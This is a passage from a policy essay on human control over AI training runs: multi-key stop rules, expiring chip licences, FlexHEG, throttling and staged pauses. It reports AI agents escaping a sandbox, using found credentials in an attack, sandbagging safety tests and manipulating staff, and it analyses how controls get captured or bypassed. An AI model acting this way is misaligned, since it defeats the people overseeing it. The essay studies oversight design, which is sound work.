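$$E(k)+D(k),$$

where E is the external cost and D the decision cost. A simple majority has no special standing in this model, and different kinds of decision call for different rules.

Unanimity removes external costs only if doing nothing is harmless, so the model fits emergencies less well. Someone who vetoes halting a dangerous run imposes an external cost on everyone else, so adding keys may at some point increase the harm people do to one another.

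In the seven-holder example, suppose there will be one real emergency with a one-hour deadline, and captured holders will abuse the power once if they have enough keys. Requiring four keys instead of three is then worthwhile if an abuse would do more than 1.25 times as much harm as a missed stop. Requiring five instead of four is worthwhile only if an abuse would do more than 45 times as much. Someone who expects a missed stop to be catastrophic would settle on four or fewer, while someone who thinks such emergencies are very unlikely might want five or six.

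Approval rules also affect honest mistakes. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising approval in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one evaluator accepts it. In a hierarchy, it must pass every evaluator in turn. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to committees that need k of n votes to approve a project.

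The same reasoning applies to stops. Suppose that each official approves 90 per cent of necessary stops and 20 per cent of unnecessary ones, and that officials make their mistakes independently.

| Approval needed from | Necessary stops approved | Unnecessary stops approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% |
| Four of seven | 99.7% | 3.3% |
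| Five of seven | 97.4% | 0.5% |

With two officials, the overseer can only reduce the risk of acting when it shouldn't by raising the risk of failing to act when it should, or the reverse, but requiring four keys out of seven reduces both. A supermajority key may therefore improve judgement as well as protect against capture. This assumes that all seven officials can be reached and that each studies the evidence separately. If six defer to the seventh, consulting them adds delay without improving the judgement.

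### Compound's seven-day wait

Cryptocurrency organisations are a useful test because they keep public, timed records of shared decisions under attack. Compound is a lending service that runs as software on the Ethereum network, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to that software. On 29 September 2021, a newly adopted change, Proposal 62, introduced a bug that let some users claim far too many COMP tokens as rewards. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the bug that evening. According to Compound's newsletter (2021), someone submitted Proposal 63 within hours to switch the rewards off.

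But every change to Compound had to pass a review, a vote and an enforced wait called a timelock. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that any repair would take at least seven days. Compound's developers had adopted this process partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

The loss had meanwhile reached $70 million by 1 October, according to CoinMarketCap. By 3 October users had taken 354,000 of the 490,000 tokens at risk, or 72 per cent. *Compound Finance Passes Proposal to Fix COMP Distribution Bug* (Young, 2021) reports that voters passed a repair on 7 October with no votes against. The repair then had to wait another two days. The total was $162 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*, though many users later returned what they had taken.

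The delay came from the waiting period, not from the number of people who had to agree. The voters were unanimous about the repair, and a single administrator bound by the same waiting period would have taken just as long.

One benefit of the delay was that it left time to cancel Proposal 63, which had won about 87 per cent of the vote. Its proposer cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken several outside services that rely on claiming COMP. An immediate shutdown would have saved many of the tokens but broken those services. That might have been the better outcome, but the people voting for it may not have known that the services would break.

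Voters did worse on Proposal 62, where they had approved the change that caused the leak by 729,781 votes to none. By Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic, independent evaluators who each had even a modest chance of spotting the bug would almost never all approve the change. Presumably most voters relied on the same few people to check the code.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova are networks that run on top of Ethereum, and holders of the ARB token vote on changes to them. In an emergency, however, any nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can change the software immediately, so any four members can block an emergency change by refusing to approve it.

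The council has used this power several times. The timings below come mostly from notices by the council and the Arbitrum Foundation, which alerts the council.

| Emergency | Clock starts | Council's action takes effect | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs that could halt the networks, 2024 | 18 September: Foundation alerts the council | 25 September | about 7 days |
| Software bug, 2025 | 13 October, 12:23 pm ET: Foundation alerts the council | 13 October, 2:30 pm ET | 2 h 7 min |
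| KelpDAO theft, 2026 | 18 April: theft | 20 April, 11:26 pm ET | 2 to 3 days |
| Governance bug, 2026 | 22 May, 00:24 BST: Foundation alerts the council | 24 May, 18:50 BST | 66 h 26 min |
| Binance theft, 2026 | 29 October, 20:05 UTC: first money leaves | 30 October, 00:08 UTC | 4 h 3 min |

The same quorum could evidently take two hours or a week, though the week was mostly by choice. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024), members received the new code and an outside audit on the morning of 21 September and began signing that evening. They had enough signatures by the following evening but waited until 25 September so that the people who run the network's computers could update their software first. The council also had a faster action ready, which would have paused the affected programs if an attacker worked out the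 flaw in the meantime.

The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) gives a more detailed chronology for 13 October. The Foundation alerted the council at 12:23 pm and called the members into an online meeting 22 minutes later. Eleven of the twelve were available. Engineers finished preparing the change at 1:48 pm, and the council took another 42 minutes to check it, sign it and put it into effect.

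In May 2026 the signing was just as fast. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May shows that the council acted 40 minutes after its transaction was ready. Review and preparation took the preceding 65 hours and 46 minutes. Any attack would have had to wait seven days in a queue, where the council could have cancelled it, so nobody had much reason to hurry.

The two thefts put the council under more pressure. In April 2026 a thief took tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, and 30,766 ether linked to the theft, worth about $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum. CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* dates the council's freeze to late on 20 April. (The Foundation's own notice puts it a day later, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO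 exploit* (2026) appeared within an hour or so of the earlier time.)

The council spent part of the delay in April looking for a workable response. "The default was do nothing," Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that developed Arbitrum, told Parameter. Then someone in the council's discussions thought of a way to isolate the stolen ether without affecting other users. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that in April the council briefly replaced the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with one that could impersonate the thief's address. The council used the replacement to move the ether out of the thief's reach, then restored the original program. Within hours of the freeze, the thief began moving the rest of the stolen funds.

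Six months later the council was much quicker. Most of the roughly $6.3 billion stolen from the exchange Binance on 29 October left in about 20 minutes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026). The council froze the part it could reach on Arbitrum about four hours after the theft began. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* suggests that it used much the same method as in April.

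Most of the frozen money was in tokens the council could not freeze. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that Tether, Circle and two other issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to ordinary currencies, froze about $2.67 billion, while the council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. Each issuer can block its own tokens without a council's approval, which is useful during a theft but leaves every holder of those tokens dependent on one company's restraint.

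The council also acts on less definite threats. On 1 October 2026, it paused the activation of new programs of one type because attacks on them were becoming more sophisticated, according to Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action*. This was a precaution, so there is no single alarm from which to measure the council's response time.

### Fewer keys or better preparation?

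Arbitrum's nine-key requirement seems to have added roughly forty minutes in each of the two cases where the notices give a separate time for signing. Members usefully spent some of that time checking the change. Most of the remaining time went on working out what to do, or on waiting when a wait seemed safe. Compound was slow because its rules imposed a delay, and Arbitrum avoided such a delay by giving a standing council the power to bypass the ordinary vote.

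The two thefts of 2026 are the best evidence that preparation saves time. The council took two or three days to act in April and four hours in October, using a similar method and, as far as is known, the same number of keys. By October its members had a tested technique and a precedent for using it. Preparation was not the only difference, however. In April the council had also coordinated with law enforcement and had to decide whether it should move someone's money at all. The Binance theft was also too large for anyone to overlook.

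Availability matters too. If each of the twelve members had a 0.8 probability of being reachable within an hour, as assumed earlier, the council would have only a 79 per cent chance of assembling nine in time. In October 2025 eleven joined, and if that were typical, the chance would be nearly 99 per cent. One midday alert in the United States can't establish a typical rate, but the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* does require members to be contactable in an emergency, to come from a range of time zones and to take part in security drills. When someone on the foundation's forum proposed unannounced drills to check response times, the reply was that members already take part in routine fire drills.

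Making holders easier to reach could help the seven-holder overseer more than requiring fewer keys. If the chance of reaching each holder within an hour rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the overseer would reach enough holders for a five-key rule 99.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than for a three-key rule at 0.8. The chance of abuse would stay at 0.018 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent under the three-key rule.

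These records probably overstate how well shared keys work in emergencies. If a council can't gather the signatures in time, it may have no action to announce, so the failure may not appear in the records. Arbitrum's members can also inspect the software they are judging, whereas key-holders asked to halt a training run might have to interpret ambiguous behaviour from evidence they are only partly allowed to see. OpenAI's staff had the evidence on 27 June and still decided that the test could continue, so a quorum might have taken much longer than forty minutes to stop it, or refused.

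Still, we can compare these times with the two deadlines in the Hugging Face incident, which fell 19 hours after the agents discovered working credentials and 76 hours after they returned to the internet. A council that acted within two or four hours would have met both. One that took 66 hours would have met only the 76-hour deadline, and Compound's procedure would have missed both.

A human quorum would have been too slow to help against something as fast as the Binance theft. On 13 October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation took 22 minutes just to call its members into a meeting, and by then the Binance thieves would have taken most of the money. For threats that fast, the key-holders would have to approve an automatic response beforehand.

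For slower emergencies, much of the cost of a supermajority key comes from keeping people ready. Arbitrum pays each of its twelve council members $5,000 a month in ARB, or $720,000 a year in total. That is less than 1 per cent of Sastry and colleagues' minimum estimate for the cost of a single run of 10^26 operations.

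## Should stopping a training run take fewer keys than continuing it?

A supermajority requirement favours whatever happens by default when the keyholders fail to agree. If five of seven must agree to stop a training run, any three can keep a dangerous one going. If the five are needed to let it continue instead, any three can halt it, and if one approval covers every data centre, they can halt training at all of them.

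If every holder votes, requiring k of n keys to continue a run is equivalent to requiring n − k + 1 keys to stop it. With seven holders, for example, a rule that five must approve continuing lets any three stop the run. The two rules give different results when a holder can't vote, perhaps because they are asleep or cut off from the network. Their absence effectively counts as a vote to continue if stopping requires approval, and as a vote to stop if continuing requires approval.

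If stopping a run takes five votes, the seven officials from the earlier example fail to stop 2.6 per cent of dangerous runs and halt 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. If continuing takes five votes, they fail to stop 0.02 per cent of dangerous runs but halt 15 per cent of harmless ones.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed making the world's AI chips stop by default. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on technologies that favour defence and spread power, he writes that if dangerous AI might be only a few years away, he would prefer to regulate it by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If liability seemed too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare.

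Under Buterin's proposal, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that needed new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the hardware would stop. Consumer devices would be exempt, and Buterin expects the inconvenience of going online for a weekly signature to discourage anyone from extending the requirement to them.

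Every chip would accept the same signatures. Each body might, for example, sign only the date of the coming week. Anyone who received the signatures could pass them on, so the bodies would have no practical way to authorise one user without authorising everybody. They might still try to give the signatures privately to a favoured army. To prevent this, the chips could also require, as Buterin mentions, a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain.

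Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. A signature that works on every chip leaves little room for such exemptions, which a legal shutdown order can include. He also objects to plans for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force limits on China. If limits are necessary, he would rather they applied to everyone equally.

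But the same rule prevents the three bodies from stopping one run alone. To halt OpenAI's test in July 2026, they would have had to halt industrial AI hardware all over the world, including any that hospitals were using. They would have been very unlikely to do that in response to some agents leaving each other messages. The soft pause suits a danger that many developers share, but it would probably not be used against one confined to a single company.

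Equal treatment doesn't remove every motive for abuse either. A government with few AI chips would lose little from a worldwide halt, and might use its influence over one of the bodies to cause a halt or to demand concessions for preventing it. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of capture, there would be a 27 per cent chance that at least one was captured and could stop the world's chips.

The bodies could also stop the chips by accident. If each failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, perhaps because of a strike or a cyberattack, the chips would halt worldwide in about one year out of seven. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make such accidents extremely rare, and would cut the chance that captured bodies could force a halt to 2.8 per cent. But it would also raise the chance that captured bodies could keep the chips running through an emergency, from 0.1 to 2.8 per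 cent.

Buterin admits that the scheme has gaps and calls it a stopgap, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do now. When US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that people should build a pause button for later use instead of slowing AI down now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. By November 2026, however, he supported slowing the race to build data centres, according to Francis (2026) in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

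Buterin remains wary of concentrated control. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues against letting well-meaning companies race ahead to have time for safety work. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he has also suggested physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation easily controls them all.

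### Licences for individual chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes an expiring licence that could stop some chips and leave others running. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing.

A block starts with a usage allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working until another licence arrives. Since each licence is valid for only one nonce, the owner can't use it twice.

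The design uses many blocks to defeat tampering. A thief who disabled one block would gain almost nothing, because faults from the others would still ruin the computation. To use the chip, he would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Ten thousand blocks would occupy only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

The design relies on licences that expire because an overseer can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location it doesn't know, especially if the owner has shielded the chip or disconnected it from the internet. In a known data centre with a cooperative operator, a stop command works faster than waiting for a licence to expire. An overseer could use both, sending the command for speed and relying on expiry to stop chips that never receive it.

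The nonce also allows the favouritism that Buterin chose to rule out. An authoriser could refuse licences to the chips in one training run while still licensing a hospital's chips, but it could just as easily refuse a rival company and license a friendly one. A chip designer who wants the overseer to be able to stop a single run has to accept this selective power and rely on key-holders or courts to restrain it.

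The signing keys would become targets. Anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips, so the paper recommends backups in several places. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, which is one reason to require signatures from several independent parties. Faulty security blocks could also stop legitimate work.

Keys that nobody can change after manufacture are also a risk because the main design uses a type of signature that a powerful quantum computer might be able to forge. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in December 2026, US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to cryptography that would withstand such attacks. The off-switch paper suggests guarding against them by mixing in blocks that use quantum-resistant signatures and others that use no cryptography at all. A chip without that mixture could become impossible to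 control while still in service.

Another recent proposal needs no regular signatures. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop, for perhaps ten years, making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Two of the researchers explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Without renewals, there would be no renewal process to capture. But inference-only chips could still run a dangerous model that somebody had already trained, unless they accepted only approved models, an option the researchers also mention.

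### Waiting for a licence to lapse

Suppose the overseer can stop a run only by refusing to renew a licence that lasts L hours. If the danger is equally likely to appear at any point in that period, the average wait is L/2, and the chance that the licence lapses before a deadline of D hours is

$$P(\text{lapses in time})=\min\left(1,\frac{D}{L}\right).$$

The table uses the two deadlines from the Hugging Face incident, 19 and 76 hours, and assumes that the overseer decides instantly not to renew.

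| Licence lasts | Average wait | Longest wait | Lapses within 19 hours | Lapses within 76 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 79% | 100% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 11% | 45% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% | 11% |

Weekly licences would usually have been too slow, and slower still if the overseer signed each one a day early to guard against network failures. A danger that appeared just after signing could then continue for eight days, the average wait would be four and a half days, and no licence would lapse within 19 hours of the first sign of danger.

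With shorter licences, a broken connection could stop legitimate work before anyone repaired it. The off-switch paper therefore suggests licences lasting days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as other ways to deliver them. Frequent renewal might also make the key-holders careless, since someone who has approved hundreds of uneventful licences may not read the evidence for the next one.

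Counting operations instead of hours can lengthen the wait further. A week's allowance for a chip working at full speed would last more than three weeks at the 30 per cent of full speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for real training runs. However, even a brief power cut would keep the chip off until the authoriser approved a new licence, because the allowance returns to zero when a chip restarts.

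### Letting junior staff stop a run

Refusing to renew is too slow for the most urgent dangers, and collecting five signatures for every stop command can also take too long. A rule could let a few people, or even one, stop a run briefly and require wider agreement to keep it stopped.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a procedure for halting training runs in a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive tasks. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a run by instructing a designated contact, who would carry out the halt without needing anyone else's permission. Technical staff would have this power because they are likely to see a danger first.

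Within an hour, the staff would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, they would take it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

Messages can move up a hierarchy that quickly if people prepare for it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver such messages in under ten minutes.

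The default would switch to stopping at certain checkpoints: before the main training began, after it ended, and before the project used the model internally or gave it new permissions. At each one, technical staff would have to show the board that going ahead was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve. Between checkpoints, a run would continue unless somebody stopped it.

Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee could sabotage the project by inventing a danger. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. Alternatively, staff could have the power to request a pause but not to start one, and another team would quickly review each request. That might be too slow if an AI could become uncontrollable within hours or minutes. She thinks the most cautious policy is to let any employee stop the run.

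If only the designated contact can carry out the halt, nobody else can stop the run when that person is captured or unreachable. The proposal reduces this risk by rotating the job among senior staff and keeping whoever holds it away from the model, in case the model has learned to manipulate people. A second contact would reduce the risk further.

Factories and oil platforms already use similar rules. At Toyota, anyone on the production line who suspects a safety or quality problem can pull a cable to stop the line. The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement made stop-work authority a requirement for offshore oil and gas in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). OSHAcademy's *Stop Work Authority (SWA)* explains that everyone on site must be able, without fear of reprisal, to stop work that creates an imminent danger.

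The offshore rule is designed to make stopping work easier than resuming it. According to the text on CustomsMobile, people told to stop must do so immediately, but work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the platform decides that the danger has passed. Someone must then record that decision in writing. Under eCFR's *When may BSEE order a suspension?*, the bureau can also suspend activities under certain offshore leases when they threaten serious or irreparable harm.

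Platform workers have an advantage over AI staff because they know what many dangers look like. The offshore rule covers conditions that someone could reasonably expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. A gas leak plainly qualifies, but the agents' message board at OpenAI might not. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June might not have stopped it even with the power to do so.

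Deciding when to resume also needs a standard, such as an offshore supervisor's check that gas has stopped leaking. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model that got around its sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to the LessWrong writer charbel raphael. It restored access weeks later with new monitoring, but charbel raphael says the standard for doing so "has not really been formalized".

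### Two keys to pause, five to extend

The seven key-holders could use a staged rule too. Suppose any two may pause a run for 72 hours, after which it resumes unless five vote to extend the pause. Some emergency laws similarly require larger majorities for longer extensions. The table uses the same assumptions as before, except that everyone has time to vote on an extension.

| | Two keys, 72-hour pause | Five keys, extension |
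|---|---|---|
| Enough holders reachable | 99.96% within an hour | nearly 100% within 72 hours |
| Holders approve a necessary stop | 99.7% within an hour | 97.4% |
| Holders approve an unnecessary stop | 42% | 0.5% |
| Captured holders can force it | 15% | 0.018% |
| Captured holders can block it | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

About 97 per cent of necessary stops would begin within an hour and continue beyond the third day. If the first order needed five keys instead of two, only 69 per cent would begin within the hour. The two-key rule would also cause many unnecessary short pauses, because two people out of seven will often be wrong at the same time.

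A 72-hour pause is long enough to include a working day after an ordinary weekend. The OpenAI alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, so a pause ordered that day would have lasted until Tuesday. The staff who knew about the message board would have had time to explain it to the leaders who still didn't know about it a week later. If a pause had been ordered on 19 July, the key holders would have had strong evidence the next day, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

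The key holders still have to use the time a pause gives them. If the pause expires while five holders wait for a perfect report, a dangerous run will resume by default. It would be safer to schedule the extension vote when the pause begins and require the developer to hand over its evidence before the vote.

### Repeated pauses and ransom

Without a limit on repeat pauses, two captured key holders could order a new pause whenever the last one expired. They could then stop the run indefinitely with only two keys, bypassing the five-key rule.

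One remedy is to let each holder join only one short pause of a given developer's work every 30 days, unless five holders later vote to extend that pause. Two captured holders could then stop the developer's work for at most 72 hours in 30 days, or 10 per cent of the time. The limit should apply to the developer rather than to each training run, since two holders could otherwise evade it by treating each restart as a new run.

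This remedy also weakens the response to a series of real emergencies. After one unsupported pause, five holders can still join a short pause, and the chance of reaching two of them within an hour is 99.3 per cent. After a second, the chance falls to 89.6 per cent. After a third, only one holder can still join a short pause, so every stop needs five keys. A developer could exploit this by provoking a few harmless alarms before doing something dangerous. The holders could guard against that by agreeing, again with five votes, to restore a pause that someone had used up in good faith.

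Captured holders could also demand a ransom. Because a paused run resumes on the third day unless the pause is extended, any three can refuse to extend a necessary pause until somebody meets their terms. If the rule instead kept the run stopped until five holders agreed to restart it, as the offshore default would suggest, three could block a harmless run and make the same demand. The automatic restart therefore protects the developer but puts the public at risk, while the indefinite stop does the opposite.

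Requiring four keys instead of five to extend a stop would make ransom harder. The chance that captured holders could block an extension would fall from 2.6 to 0.27 per cent, while the chance that they could force one would rise to 0.27 per cent. The officials would also approve 3.3 per cent of unnecessary extensions instead of 0.5 per cent. Four keys look better than five unless a long wrongful stop is much worse than a dangerous restart.

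### The cost of an interrupted run

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so a paused run can normally restart from the last copy. The developer mostly loses time. If a run costs $100 million and lasts 100 days, a 72-hour pause wastes about $3 million of computing, plus any unsaved work. The developer might also lose its lead over a competitor, which gives that competitor a reason to bribe two key holders.

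Stopping a whole site costs much more than stopping a single run. Sastry and colleagues' estimate for a run of 10^26 operations implies that an H100 costs roughly $1 an hour. The New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, so at that price 72 hours of its computing would be worth about $50 million. The pause order should therefore name a single run where possible, although the key holders may not know which chips that run is using.

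Short pauses can still be worth their cost when false alarms are common. Suppose there are 100 false alarms for every emergency with a one-hour deadline, and the officials pause training in 42 per cent of them. At $3 million each, those pauses cost about $127 million. The staged rule raises the chance of a successful stop by about 28 percentage points compared with requiring five keys at the start, so it is worth its cost if a missed stop would do more than about $450 million of harm. If every pause stopped a site as large as New Carlisle, the harm would have to exceed about $7.5 billion.

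## Can an overseer with narrow powers and little information stop an unforeseen danger?

To stop an unforeseen danger, an overseer needs the power to act and enough information to know that it should. Narrow powers limit what it can do, and disclosure limits restrict what it can know. Giving it more power doesn't make up for missing information, because an overseer that can't see what is happening would use the extra power mostly for wrongful stops. More information is also of little use if the overseer can't act on it.

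### How FlexHEG works

Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to build an overseer's powers into AI chips while allowing those powers to be changed later. David Dalrymple came up with the original idea, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small second computer, the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations, keep logs and block work. It would also hold a private key to sign statements about the chip that outsiders could check. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper response would erase the key and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design keeps the tamper response separate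 from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

An overseer could use the hardware only for verification. The owner would then choose whether to send signed statements, and nobody would gain a new power to stop a run. Alternatively, the processor could enforce rules by refusing work that broke them. A rule might cap the operations in a training run, require safety tests at intervals during training, or keep a finished model's weights from leaving FlexHEG chips.

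Deploying the system would take years. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that chips with it built in would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding it to existing hardware might take two to four years if the work went smoothly.

### Who can change the rules?

Rules written before a danger appears probably won't mention it. FlexHEG's usefulness against a new danger therefore depends on who can change the rules and how fast.

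The chips would accept new rules only with enough valid signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* focuses on a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign. This makes it hard for one of them to use the rules for its own political ends. But the rules can then be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept, and a larger group takes longer to agree. A state that had secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips could also refuse to sign the fix. Requiring only a supermajority would remove that veto, but the majority could then pass a rule slowing the type of chip an outvoted state mainly used.

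Chip owners might also delay installing a rule they disliked. Each set of rules would therefore expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock until its owner installed the current set. An owner could still work under the old rules for up to three months, or six weeks on average if new rules arrived at random times. Both are much longer than the two deadlines in the Hugging Face incident, which were 19 and 76 hours. Such updates could help against a type of danger that will recur, but the overseer would need a stop command or a short expiring licence to halt a run already in progress. The approvers could shorten the three months if AI began to change faster.

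Being able to update the rules can also turn a narrow power into a broad one. Chips might at first enforce only a ceiling on operations, but an update with the right signatures could make them report their location or refuse one company's work. Under Petrie and Aarne's design, an update could even change who approves later updates. If updates needed keys from five of seven holders, five captured holders could vote to require only one key from then on. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of having five captured holders is just 0.018 per cent, but a single vote would be enough to make this change.

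Dalrymple originally wanted the rules to restrict future rules, so that nobody could add such requirements. The FlexHEG reports judge this infeasible, at least for early versions. Designers would need to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely and formally, and enforce those definitions with firmware that nobody could ever correct.

A simpler way to limit the overseer is a ratchet, which lets rules become looser but never tighter. It would protect users from abusive new rules, but it would prevent the overseer from adding a restriction when a new danger appeared. Another option is to guarantee that small clusters of chips can always run whatever their owners like. If such clusters later proved dangerous, the overseer couldn't withdraw the guarantee.

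Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different majorities. For example, four of seven holders might be able to set the ceiling anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, while a new type of rule would need six. The holders could then respond quickly to a new danger if they could address it by changing a number that was already adjustable.

### Fixed ceilings and gradual slowing

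That number is usually the amount of computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a ceiling on it partly because tests for dangerous abilities can miss failures that nobody has thought of, whereas a ceiling blocks every run that would exceed it, whatever the run would have produced. They mention proposed limits of 10^25 operations for a run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster at that limit would contain about 100,000 H100 chips and, at 30 per cent of full speed, would reach the limit for a run in about four days.

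Ceilings go out of date as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a ceiling set at a tenth of what an ability requires today would stop blocking that ability after about three years and four months. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, with a large safety margin. The panel could lower the ceiling when a model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests using less computation, but by then somebody would already have trained that more efficient model.

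A ceiling also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) proposes chips that an overseer could slow by degrees while they are running. The paper contrasts this with fixed caps, which prevent a chip from ever running the most advanced AI, and with full shutdown, which also stops harmless work.

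One method restricts the fast memory on the chip, which leaves its arithmetic units waiting for data. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting a memory resource to one-eighth reduced performance by up to 80 per cent. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a second. Shrinking one memory cache greatly slowed the processing of a prompt but had little effect on writing the reply. Making the same cache respond more slowly greatly slowed the writing of the reply instead. An overseer would therefore have to know which kind of work to slow, or use several controls together.

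The table shows what slowing the chips could gain, assuming that the danger develops in proportion to their speed. The cost is for 72 hours of a 100-day, $100 million training run.

| Chip speed | A 19-hour deadline becomes | Computing lost in 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 hours | none |
| 50% | 38 hours | $1.5 million |
| 20% | 95 hours | $2.4 million |
| 0% | no deadline while the chips are stopped | $3 million |

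At 20 per cent speed, even a council that took 66 hours to act, as Arbitrum's did in May 2026, would meet the deadline. But a complete pause would be safer and cost only $0.6 million more. Slowing makes most sense when a complete pause would interrupt something important on the same chips, or when key-holders would refuse a pause but accept a slowdown.

Agents might also slow down less than the chips do, because they spend some of their time waiting for other computers to respond. Ma and Forzani simulated models in use but didn't test training. They also leave it to others to work out how to detect the danger.

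### What verification reveals

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that people who govern AI often have too little information to tell when they should intervene. Privacy-preserving verification would give them some of that information without exposing a developer's secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computation a developer used, how the chips were connected and where they were. The paper warns that careless designs could also help governments spy on citizens.

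*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists two technologies for confidential checks. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't read. A FlexHEG chip could similarly sign a statement that a run used fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number.

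A chip could prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The reply time usually identifies only the country, and the chip could delay its reply to reveal even less.

| Question about a run | What a privacy-preserving check could tell the overseer |
|---|---|
| How much computation did it use? | The amount, or only whether it was below a limit |
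| How long did it last, and on how many chips? | Both |
| Where were the chips? | The approximate location |
| What kind of training was it? | Perhaps the general type, such as reinforcement learning |
| What data did it use? | Whether the data came from a set that somebody had already audited |
| How did the model score on safety tests? | The scores, though a developer might train it to underperform |
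| What is the model for? | Nothing reliable |
| Does it do anything dangerous that nobody tests for? | Nothing |

The chip can't determine what a computation is for because the same computation may serve opposite purposes. A model searching software for security flaws does much the same work whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

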